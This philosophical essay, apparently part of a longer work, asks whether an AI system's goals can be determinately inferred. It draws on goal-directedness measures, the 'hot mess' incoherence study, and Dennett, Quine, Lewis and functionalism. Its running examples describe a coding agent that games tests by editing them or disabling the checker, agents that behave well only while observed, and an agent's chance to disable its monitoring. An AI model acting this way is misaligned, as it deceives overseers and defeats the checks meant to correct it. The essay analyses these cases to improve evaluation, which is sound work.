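People nevertheless infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For a trained network, a developer also has evidence from outside the system's behaviour, namely what its training rewarded. If training rewarded the coding agent for passing tests, it is unlikely to have produced an agent that hates editing tests. This evidence is imperfect, since a system may not end up with the goal that its training rewarded.

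Armstrong and Mindermann write as though a person has one true pair of planner and reward function that observation can't reveal, which would mean that behaviour underdetermines the person's goals. But if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, there is no hidden true pair, and their theorem is an argument for indeterminacy instead.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

One could ask how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does, instead of looking for the one true reward function. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take this idea from Dennett and use it to build a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

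The measure compares the system's behaviour with that of imaginary agents that pursue the goal with varying skill and are otherwise as random as possible. Let U be a utility function, which scores outcomes. For a single decision, the imaginary agent takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a). At β = 0 it acts at random. As β grows, it takes the best action more reliably, and with a negative β it favours the worst. The system's goal-directedness towards U is

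the maximum over β of the average of [log p_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where a is the action the system took, p_β(a) is the probability that the imaginary agent would take it, n is the number of actions available, and the logarithms are natural. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms. The result shows how much better the goal predicts the actions than random guessing does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

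1. The imaginary agent goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The best match is an agent that also does so 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, with β at −log 2, which is the same score as one that goes to it 80% of the time. Like the table of planners, the score therefore doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

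A score of 0.19 could also mean that the mouse badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for all purely behavioural measures, since an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability to succeed. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues use for language models, is to measure an agent's abilities separately and compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

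### No cheese, a black hole and cheddar

The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measures like this one depend on how the researcher describes the situation. In their first example, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy then does equally well at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally, which raises the question of whether it counts as pursuing cheese.

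The measure survives this objection. When all actions have the same expected utility, the imaginary agent acts at random for every β, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally directed towards cheese. This is true, but only because every behaviour scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides, and a grid without cheese provides none. The mouse may still want cheese, but testing that requires a grid that contains some.

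In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function that its decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof applies to the black hole, since the mouse's choice does change which states it passes through on the way. Even if it doesn't, the definition still gives a score of 0, because going left and going right have the same expected utility. A mouse that always falls in from the left would score 0.69 if the researcher chose a utility function based on which side it goes to instead of where it ends up.

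A harder objection is that we can describe a goal more or less finely. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, cheddar, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If the only food in the experiment is one piece of cheddar, a mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69 for every goal the cheddar satisfies.

New tests can separate some of them. Suppose that half the trials offer cheddar or nothing, and the other half offer cheddar or brie. The measure then gives these scores:

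| What the mouse does | Score for "cheese" | Score for "cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheddar | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Prefers cheddar to nothing, but goes to cheddar or brie at random | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The scores correctly favour cheddar for the first mouse and cheese for the second. So the measure can distinguish any two goals that lead to different choices in some test a researcher can run, but not goals that always lead to the same choices. A researcher can always describe the goal a little more finely than the tests so far can distinguish.

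MacDermott and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own experiment. They computed optimal policies for a grid world in which one to four squares counted as the goal. As the number of goal squares rose, the score for the real reward function fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal that included only those squares predicted this better than the goal the policies were optimised for, so it scored higher.

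It also cannot always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can affect its target only through some intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. If the server agent could have affected its job only through administrator access, it would have scored at least as high for access as for finishing the job.

The choice of variables matters most for language models. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text wouldn't be very informative. Someone has to choose which effects in the world to consider, and the score won't reflect a goal that concerns an effect they left out.

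Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They add that the score becomes intractable to calculate when several agents respond to one another, and recommend observing how agents behave in realistic simulations without first deciding what their goals are. Their conclusion is stronger than their examples support. Once a researcher has fixed the variables, the utility function and the situations, the score can be calculated, and two researchers who disagree about it can find the mistake. But nothing in the system's behaviour determines which variables to use, so the measure can rank the goals a researcher proposes without showing that those were the right goals to consider.

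### Do failures look like the pursuit of a goal?

All of these problems arise because too many goals fit a system's behaviour. Behaviour could also be so inconsistent that no goal fits it well. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that such inconsistency becomes more common as systems get more intelligent, an idea known as the hot mess theory. In a survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

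Rankings like these are subjective, so Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the errors of AI models. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run:

error = bias² + variance.

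They call the share of the error that comes from variance its error-incoherence. Suppose a program has to pass two tests, and one model always passes the first and fails the second. Its average result is (1, 0) and the target is (1, 1), so the bias² is 1, the variance is 0 and the error-incoherence is 0. A second model makes just as many mistakes, but which test it fails varies at random from run to run. Its average result is (0.5, 0.5), so the bias² and the variance are both 0.5, and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

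The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two groups. On the science questions and software repairs, the longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

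Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. But an agent can't average over several attempts when its first action is irreversible, such as deleting a file.

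Hägele and colleagues take this as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

However, a system can show bias without having a goal, or variance while pursuing one. A model that has learned a false date will give the same wrong answer every time without aiming at anything, while a good poker player varies how often they bluff in order to win. An agent determined to cheat might use a different method on each run, so it would look consistent only if we compared its aims rather than its methods. This is again the problem of how finely to describe a goal.

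The share of variance also does not measure how often a model fails. For a single test that a model either passes or fails, the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes on 29 runs out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.97, even though few systems would be easier to describe as trying to pass.

The calculation also needs a known target. If an agent hits the target for the wrong reason, there is no error to split, so a model that behaved well only because it expected someone to check would have a perfect record. Hägele and colleagues accept that their framework does little to address hidden or open-ended goals. Their results make it harder to attribute a model's failures on the long tasks they measured to one fixed wrong goal, but they don't show what the model is trying to do when it succeeds.

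## Is a goal only a pattern that makes behaviour predictable?

Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal is part of the best way to predict what the system does. He denied that there is a further, true goal behind the behaviour. His view is a form of interpretationism, which holds that to have a belief or goal is to be best interpreted as having it. If this is correct, a developer who has found the most predictive interpretation of an agent has missed nothing about its goals. The difficulty is that two interpretations may predict equally well.

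### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compared three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does in judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as someone designed it to. This is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent:

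1. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its situation and purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires according to those beliefs.

The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but it doesn't always help. Dennett's example is a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the desire to match. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can assume that it wants to win, and so narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

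Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people particle by particle, and so don't need the intentional stance. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw the broker as wanting to buy shares, they would miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that the pattern is there whether or not anyone uses it.

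### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more precise with pictures of 900 dots, each black or white. A program printed alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, which form stripes, and then added random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule for the stripes and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits.

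The length of the description depends on the noise. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 422 bits, plus a little for the rule. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900, and no stripes remain. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the dots that is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

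This test makes patterns objective, but two different patterns in the same data can both pass it. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a complicated rule with an error rate of only 5%. Brown's predictions are more accurate, but Jones's take less work, so Jones can place more bets and may get just as rich.

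Descriptions of an agent's goals can compete in the same way. "It wants the tests to pass" is a short description of a coding agent but may have many exceptions, while "It wants working code but takes shortcuts on long jobs" is longer and may have fewer. If each lets us record what the agent did more briefly, each describes a real pattern, even though they disagree about what the agent wants.

### From rabbits to temperature scales

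The idea that conflicting interpretations can be equally good comes from an argument about translation in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist has to translate an unknown language from scratch, and a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit!" seems a fair translation of the whole remark, but the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that the word might apply to rabbits or to temporal stages of rabbits (brief slices of a rabbit's life).

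The linguist could point twice at the same animal and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but must first have translated "is the same as". If the native phrase does mean that, a "yes" suggests that "gavagai" means *rabbit*, but if it means "belongs to the same animal as", the same answer fits *rabbit stage*, because a change in one translation makes up for a change in the other. Quine held that whole translation manuals could differ like this and still fit everything that speakers are disposed to say. *Quine on Meaning and Translation* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Quine adds that translations can diverge less when a sentence is closely tied to what the speaker is sensing. By the same reasoning, rival interpretations of a model should differ less about whether it thinks a test has failed than about whether it values honesty.

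Donald Davidson extended the argument from words to minds, because an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. But he found the result almost trivial. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 0° Celsius is also at 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody infers from this that temperature isn't real.

The comparison works for temperature because a fixed rule, F = 1.8C + 32, converts every reading on one scale into a reading on the other. The paired readings are true in exactly the same circumstances, so no observation could favour one scale. Strengths of desire can be related in the same way. An agent that scores three outcomes 0, 1 and 10 makes the same choices, even between gambles, as one that scores them 5, 7 and 25, because the second set is just the first doubled with 5 added. No rule of this kind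 turns 0, 1 and 10 into 0, 9 and 10, and those two sets of scores can lead to different choices, as the earlier gamble showed.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales holds when a fixed rule turns every ascription in one interpretation into an ascription in the other, and both interpretations give the same predictions in every possible situation. For example, an agent can be described as maximising a reward or as minimising the same reward with its sign reversed, and these two descriptions pass the test. The rule has to convert the whole interpretation, so a helper who combined the reward from one description with the planner from the other would make the same kind of mistake as someone who read 30° Celsius as 30° Fahrenheit.

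### Rivals that make different predictions

Dennett calls the temperature analogy flawed because interpretations of real people are patterns with noise, and two interpretations of the same person can lead to different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a good general account of a woman called Ella, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors his account allowed for, just as Brown did when Ella ordered steak instead of lobster.

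Suppose Brown thinks a coding agent wants its tests to pass, Jones thinks it wants the user's approval, and both predict what it will do on 1,000 jobs. They are both right on 850 jobs and both wrong on 50. Only Brown is right on another 50, and only Jones is right on the last 50. Each is right 90% of the time, so they are tied. If the jobs only Brown got right were all long and the jobs only Jones got right were all short, they could merge their accounts into one that is right 95% of the time, and the tie would be over. Dennett claims that there may be no such regularity to find, in which case the tie would last and no deeper fact would make one account the true one.

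Some interpretations are still worse than others. If an interpreter has to save a failed prediction by saying that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to explain that belief with another equally odd one, the interpretation is bad. Dennett admits that a close look at Ella's brain just before the act would have favoured Brown's prediction. But that means giving up the intentional stance for a lower-level one, and it corrects one prediction without showing that Brown's whole account is better. Developers can do the same with a network at any time by running it, but they could still disagree about its goals after learning what it does on that job.

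Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Two developers might similarly disagree about whether the agent's edits to tests are successes or errors. If their views suggest different repairs, this can become a disagreement about predictions, because they can try the repairs and see which one works.

| How two interpretations are related | Example | What would settle it |
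|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule converts one into the other, and they agree on every prediction | Scores of 0, 1, 10 and 5, 7, 25 | There is nothing to settle |
| They agree on every prediction but not on what counts as an error | Edited tests as successes or as lapses | On Dennett's view, nothing |
| They disagree on some predictions, and one is right more often | "Wants passing tests" beats "wants approval" | More observations |
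| They disagree on some predictions, and neither is better overall | Each is right on 90% of jobs, with no pattern in the rest | On Dennett's view, nothing |

The argument shows only that a lasting tie between interpretations is possible. Dennett had earlier said that radically different but equally good interpretations were practically negligible for human beings. Nobody has shown whether they are negligible for language models.

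### What would all the physical facts settle?

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined interpreting a person called Karl while knowing far more than Dennett's interpreters, who watch from outside. Lewis's interpreter knows the state of every particle in Karl, Karl's history, and what would have happened under other conditions. Lewis asked how far these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He assumed that nothing else could determine it, so two physically identical Karls could not have different desires. Therefore, if the physical facts leave a question about Karl's desires open, it has no determinate answer.

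Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation. Under the Rationalisation Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions has the highest expected utility of those available. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl believes and wants roughly what we would if we had lived his life. The other four constraints connect his beliefs and desires with his language.

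Lewis conceded that no interpretation may satisfy all the constraints perfectly, and that different compromises between them may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ about beliefs or desires. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis called this a credo, and it is a statement of confidence rather than an argument. The credo doesn't conflict with Dennett's example, because Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella are both imperfect.

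People often read Lewis's later work as adding a constraint of the kind he had in mind, a preference for interpretations that use objectively natural properties. *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* argues that his position was more complicated. Such a preference would favour "it wants the tests to pass" over "it wants the tests to pass until 2030 and to fail after that", though both fit the evidence so far equally well. But "it wants to behave well while someone is checking" also looks contrived, and a developer can't dismiss that goal on those grounds.

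Charity is harder to apply to a network than to Karl. We can guess fairly well what we would want if we had had Karl's upbringing, but not if we had been trained on trillions of words. In Davidson's version of the principle, the interpreter tries to read the subject as a lover of the good. An auditor who did this would be assuming part of what they are supposed to find out.

### Is an AI system really an agent?

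If Dennett is right, whether a language model with access to tools is really an agent or only acts like one is just a question of how well we can predict it by treating it as an agent. How much that helps depends partly on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by saying that it wants the room to be warmer, but someone who doesn't understand it may find this useful. One can argue from this that no observer-independent fact makes something an agent, although there is a fact about how well a particular observer can predict it by treating it as one.

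Dennett would accept only part of this argument. He rejected the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is objective, and the Martians who don't need it still miss a pattern. The pattern exists for every observer, though it is more useful to some than to others.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) argues for applying Dennett's approach to language models because developers train them instead of programming their solutions, and because knowing about the chips and layers hardly helps anyone prompt them. One reader objected that the approach still fails when a model makes things up. Another pointed out that we use "want" for both thermostats and people but expect very different things of them. It isn't obvious which expectations to bring to a language model.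 For people, Dennett starts from a familiar list of desires, including survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain. We have no such list for language models, so we have much less to go on when attributing desires to them.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a way to tell when talk of goals is worthwhile. He notes that an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and that no single chemical mechanism is likely to cover just those cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food. A thermostat, by contrast, has one mechanism that explains everything it does. By this standard, saying that a coding agent wants its tests to pass would be informative if the agent rewrites some tests, copies the expected answers into its code and switches off the checker, and no single mechanism explains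 all three. If the agent only ever repeats a trick from an example in its prompt, saying that it has this goal adds nothing to the explanation.

### What would a thought log record?

Chalmers's thought log would be a record of an AI system's attitudes, which a program would produce from the algorithmic facts about the system and any relevant facts about its surroundings. The log can't be complete, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

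*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that there may be no unique log to recover unless we reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. This matters to developers because, as the abstract also notes, a system's trustworthiness seems to depend on its beliefs and desires, so two equally good logs could support different conclusions about whether to trust it.

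Chalmers can reject interpretationism, because his project doesn't depend on it. He expects a theory of content to combine what a state leads to with what it carries information about, and he grants that theories based only on what a state leads to often leave its content indeterminate. Adding information would remove some of this indeterminacy. If a state is active when tests pass, whether or not the user is pleased, it is more likely to be about tests than about approval. But information can't separate things that always occur together. Whatever carries information about rabbits also carries information about rabbit stages, and in the two-neuron chatbot's data, every accurate statement is also a welcome one.

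Finding strict enough constraints is harder, since even Lewis's allow equally good compromises. But a log may not need to be unique to be useful, and the dilemma is a problem only if every entry must be the one correct answer. If two logs differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, researchers can use either, as long as they don't combine entries from both. If the logs differ as Brown's and Jones's accounts of the coding agent do, the program could record both and mark where their predictions differ.

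Even a unique log could be misleadingly exact. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and is asked "How many?" The customer had no number in mind, but putting desires into words often leads us to state them more precisely than we have them. A log written in sentences has the same problem. The entry "Goal: the user approves of this answer" may distinguish approval from accuracy when nothing in the network corresponds to that distinction.

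### Starting from behaviour

Developers could also set these questions aside and study conduct directly, as Friedman and Duede recommend. They draw on an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they then applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

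Friedman and Duede call their approach ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. Researchers vary a model's circumstances and record what it writes and which tools it uses. They can change its training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Varying the setting matters because some states look alike in any one setting. A barrister may act in court as if a client is innocent without believing it. To tell belief from this kind of acceptance, one has to change the evidence and the stakes and see whether the person's conduct changes.

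Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models next read about the subject or debated it, and answered again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. A developer doesn't need to decide whether a model ever believed anything to learn from this that long conversations may change its behaviour.

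Friedman and Duede want such tests to be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coding agent doesn't edit tests, and it completes 100 suitable jobs without doing so. If it edited tests on 5% of such jobs, it would have only a 0.6% chance of completing all 100 without an edit, so this is a severe test of whether the rate is that high. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 61%, so the test isn't severe for a rate that low. If the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, no number of detectable tests will be severe.

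The approach avoids the dilemma about thought logs because it doesn't require anyone to ascribe attitudes. But Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one context need not carry over to another, and regard this caution as a virtue. An ascribed goal is useful largely because it carries over to new contexts. If we know that someone wants to catch a train, we can predict what they will do when the escalator breaks, even if we have never seen them in that situation.

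### Different insides, same pattern

Critics of the intentional stance object that it treats systems as alike when their insides are very different. Dennett accepted this. He wrote that if Martians are smart enough to reach Earth, they have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure". He also gives a second way to produce the stripes in the dot pictures. A program scatters dots around five centres and then repeatedly sharpens the contrast, without following a rule about blocks of ten. A close look would show edges in slightly different places, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this and call both pictures striped.

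The worrying case for a developer is a pair of coding agents that have never edited a test, where one has the goal of doing honest work and the other would cheat if it were sure that nobody would check. Dennett can say that these two have different goals, because they would act differently when unobserved and so different interpretations predict them best. The objection applies in full only to systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, and a developer who cares about conduct has less reason to tell those apart.

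Dennett also argued that rich behaviour limits what a system's internals can be like. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing ties its states to heat in particular. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would become harder to use for anything else, until only one interpretation of its states was practically possible, though others would remain possible in principle. Language models are far more versatile than thermostats, which is some reason to expect fewer rival interpretations. But the example is about what a system's states refer to, and it doesn't show that versatility also determines which goals are ends and which are means, or whether the system wants approval or accuracy.

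### Will the pattern continue?

The other objection is about trust. Suppose a coding agent has completed 1,000 jobs, and the tests were correct on all of them. "It wants the tests to pass" and "it wants working code" predict its conduct equally well and are about equally short, so both describe real patterns in the record. Their predictions first differ on a job with a faulty test, where only an agent that wants passing tests will break working code to satisfy it. There is a fact about what this agent would do on that job, but we can't learn it from the agent's success so far, so the case is one of underdetermination.

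A defender of Dennett can reply that the best interpretation is the one that also predicts new situations. This fits Dennett's definition, which also covers behaviour that nobody has observed yet. But then nobody can be sure which interpretation is best until those situations arise, and for some of them, such as an agent's first chance to disable its own monitoring, a developer needs to know beforehand.

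Dennett thought that selection maintains such patterns, much as it maintains the shape of a bird's wing without the bird containing a statement of the laws of aerodynamics. Training is also a kind of selection, so we can expect a network's pattern of behaviour to persist in situations like those in training. But if no training job had a faulty test, training did not select between the two goals. To predict how the agent will respond to its first faulty test, the developer needs to know what produces its choices, which may differ between two agents with the same record.

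## Is a goal a causal role, and does the role depend on the decomposition?

Functionalists hold that an inner state is a goal because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with pain, a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, anxiety and a desire for it to stop. In people, the activity of certain nerve fibres may fill this role, but a state of a silicon-based Martian could fill it too, and so, in principle, could a state of a neural network.

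If a goal is a causal role, researchers might find an AI system's goals by tracing causes inside the network. But rival decompositions contain different inner states with different effects, so which goals researchers find may depend on how much of the causal detail counts as part of a goal's role.

### Defining a want by what it does

A definition of this kind can seem circular, because wants and beliefs lead to action only in combination, so defining one requires mentioning the other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, avoided the circle by defining all the terms at once. He compared everyday psychology to a detective's account of a murder, in which X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The detective doesn't say who X, Y and Z are, but the story gives each of them a role. If it is true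 of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

For wanting, the method works like this:

1. Collect the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows. One might be that people who want something, and believe that an action will bring it about, tend to do it unless they want something else more.
2. Join the platitudes into one long statement. Lewis asked only that most of them be true, so a few mistakes do no harm.
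3. Replace "wanting" with a variable x, "believing" with y, and so on for every mental term. The words for inputs and behaviour stay, as Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*.
4. Wanting is then whatever takes the place of x in the one set of states that makes the statement true.

Here is a small part of such a statement for a coding agent. There are states x and y such that reading the test file tends to cause y, x and y together tend to cause the agent to edit the tests, and a report that every test has passed tends to make the agent stop. Here x is wanting the tests to pass, and y is believing that an edit would make them pass. The agent wants the tests to pass if one of its states plays x's role, and doesn't want this if none of its states comes close to playing that role.

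### What if two sets of states fit?

Lewis's definition requires exactly one set of states. Suppose the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and also of Green, White and Scarlet. Then "X" is like "the moon of Mars", which fails to pick anything out because Mars has two moons. In 1972, Lewis was inclined to say that such names refer to nothing. Because he defined all the mental terms together, a network with two equally good sets of candidates would then have no wants or beliefs at all. This seems too harsh, since either set would have been good enough on its own.

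Lewis later changed his mind and suggested, in *Reduction of Mind*, that the names may be ambiguous between the candidates. If the agent wants passing tests on both readings, we don't need to choose between them, but if the readings differ, whether it wants passing tests has no single answer until someone specifies which reading is meant. This sort of indeterminacy didn't trouble Lewis much. The line between simmering and boiling is vague, but boiling is still a physical process. He also thought that when a simple label neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to, some subtler description does apply. There may be no fact about whether you love someone, but it may still be a fact that you are in a certain equivocal state of mind. A network could similarly be in an equivocal state about approval.

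Other functionalists identify wanting with the property of having some state that fills the role, rather than with the state itself. They could drop the requirement of a unique set and say that a network with two states that fill the role still wants the thing. But this helps only if both sets give the network the same wants, and rival dictionaries may give it different ones.

### Coarse roles and fine roles

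The number of sets that fit depends on how detailed the role is. A coarse role covers only what a system is disposed to do in various circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines wanting something in this way, as a tendency to do whatever would help achieve it if one's beliefs were true.

A fine role also covers the transitions between inner states. In his early functionalism, Hilary Putnam described these with a machine table, in which each line has the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O". Two machines with different tables can always give the same final answer. For example, one machine might add up a shopping bill as the items arrive, while another stores the prices and adds them at the end. The first machine's inner states are running totals and the second's are lists of prices, so changing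 a state halfway through would have different effects.

Functionalists disagree about how fine the roles should be. Analytic functionalists define them using only common sense, so their roles are fairly coarse. Critics object that something without a mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, might fill them. Psychofunctionalists take finer roles from scientific psychology, but then a creature whose states only roughly match ours might not count as having beliefs or desires like ours. A language model probably differs from a person in most of the details, so the choice between coarse and fine roles could determine whether it has goals.

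### Why the disagreement might be harmless

If coarse roles are enough, there is a short argument that rival decompositions pose no threat to the facts about a network's goals:

1. A system's goals depend only on how it is disposed to act in every possible circumstance.
2. A network's input–output function, which gives the probability of each output for each possible input, fixes these dispositions.
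3. All faithful decompositions of a network share its input–output function, because they describe the same network.
4. So the network's goals are the same whichever decomposition researchers use.

An agent's behavior also depends on its tools and surroundings, but those don't change with the decomposition either. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, but an inaccurate description of a network doesn't change what the network does.

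Some philosophers who write about language models accept something like the first premise. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism doesn't require each belief or intention to correspond to a particular neuron or other inner part. A system may have these attitudes because of patterns in its behaviour as a whole. *AI Wellbeing* similarly concludes that theories based on dispositions to act require no particular internal structure, so on some of them even simple reinforcement learning agents would have beliefs.

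The three dictionaries for the two-neuron chatbot all rebuild its activations exactly, but deleting the approval feature leaves a welcome truth with a score of 2, 0 or 4, depending on the dictionary. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that the chatbot itself gives a welcome truth a score of 4 and a welcome falsehood a score of 2, whichever dictionary we use. To find out how it treats a truth the user would dislike, a developer can give it one and read the score, which doesn't depend on the dictionary either. If the network can't register a statement as both true and unwelcome, a preference for approval over truth could never affect its conduct, so on the coarse view it has no such preference.

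The argument is valid, but it shows only that goals don't vary with the decomposition. Several sets of goals could still be equally correct, because Stalnaker's definition ties a system's desires to its beliefs without fixing what those beliefs are. An agent that edits tests may want them to pass and believe that editing will achieve this, or it may want to annoy the user and believe that editing will do that. Observing the agent in more circumstances would rule out many such pairs of beliefs and desires, but the earlier results about planners and rewards showed that some rival pairs fit a system's behaviour in every circumstance. Coarse functionalism therefore removes the indeterminacy that comes from the decomposition, but not the indeterminacy between these pairs.

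### Which inner states are there?

One can also reject the first premise. Functionalists moved beyond behaviourism partly because dispositions to act are a poor guide to any single mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gene, who believes it will rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A skilled actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any. To describe these cases correctly, we have to say how several inner states combine.

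If a want's role includes such combinations, then a network has the want only if it has a certain inner state and would work differently without that state. Rival decompositions disagree on both points.

Suppose that wanting approval requires a state that is active for every welcome statement and raises the chatbot's score by the same amount whether or not the statement is true. Dictionary A contains such a state, since its approval feature always adds 2. In dictionary B, the feature b₁ is active for every welcome statement but adds 4 for true ones and 2 for false ones, so it fits the role badly. Dictionary C has nothing that fits, because one of its features is active only for falsehoods and the other only for truths. By this standard, the chatbot wants approval if its real inner states are the ones listed in A, but not if they are the ones listed in C.

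A defender of the original argument can reply that the three dictionaries give the same score for every activation. They also describe the same weights, so they can't differ on how further training would change the network. They differ only on which physical change counts as removing the want. Lewis suggested that if indeterminacy always arises because we haven't decided what our words refer to, then the things themselves are not indeterminate. On this view, everything about the chatbot is definite except whether the phrase "wants approval" applies to it.

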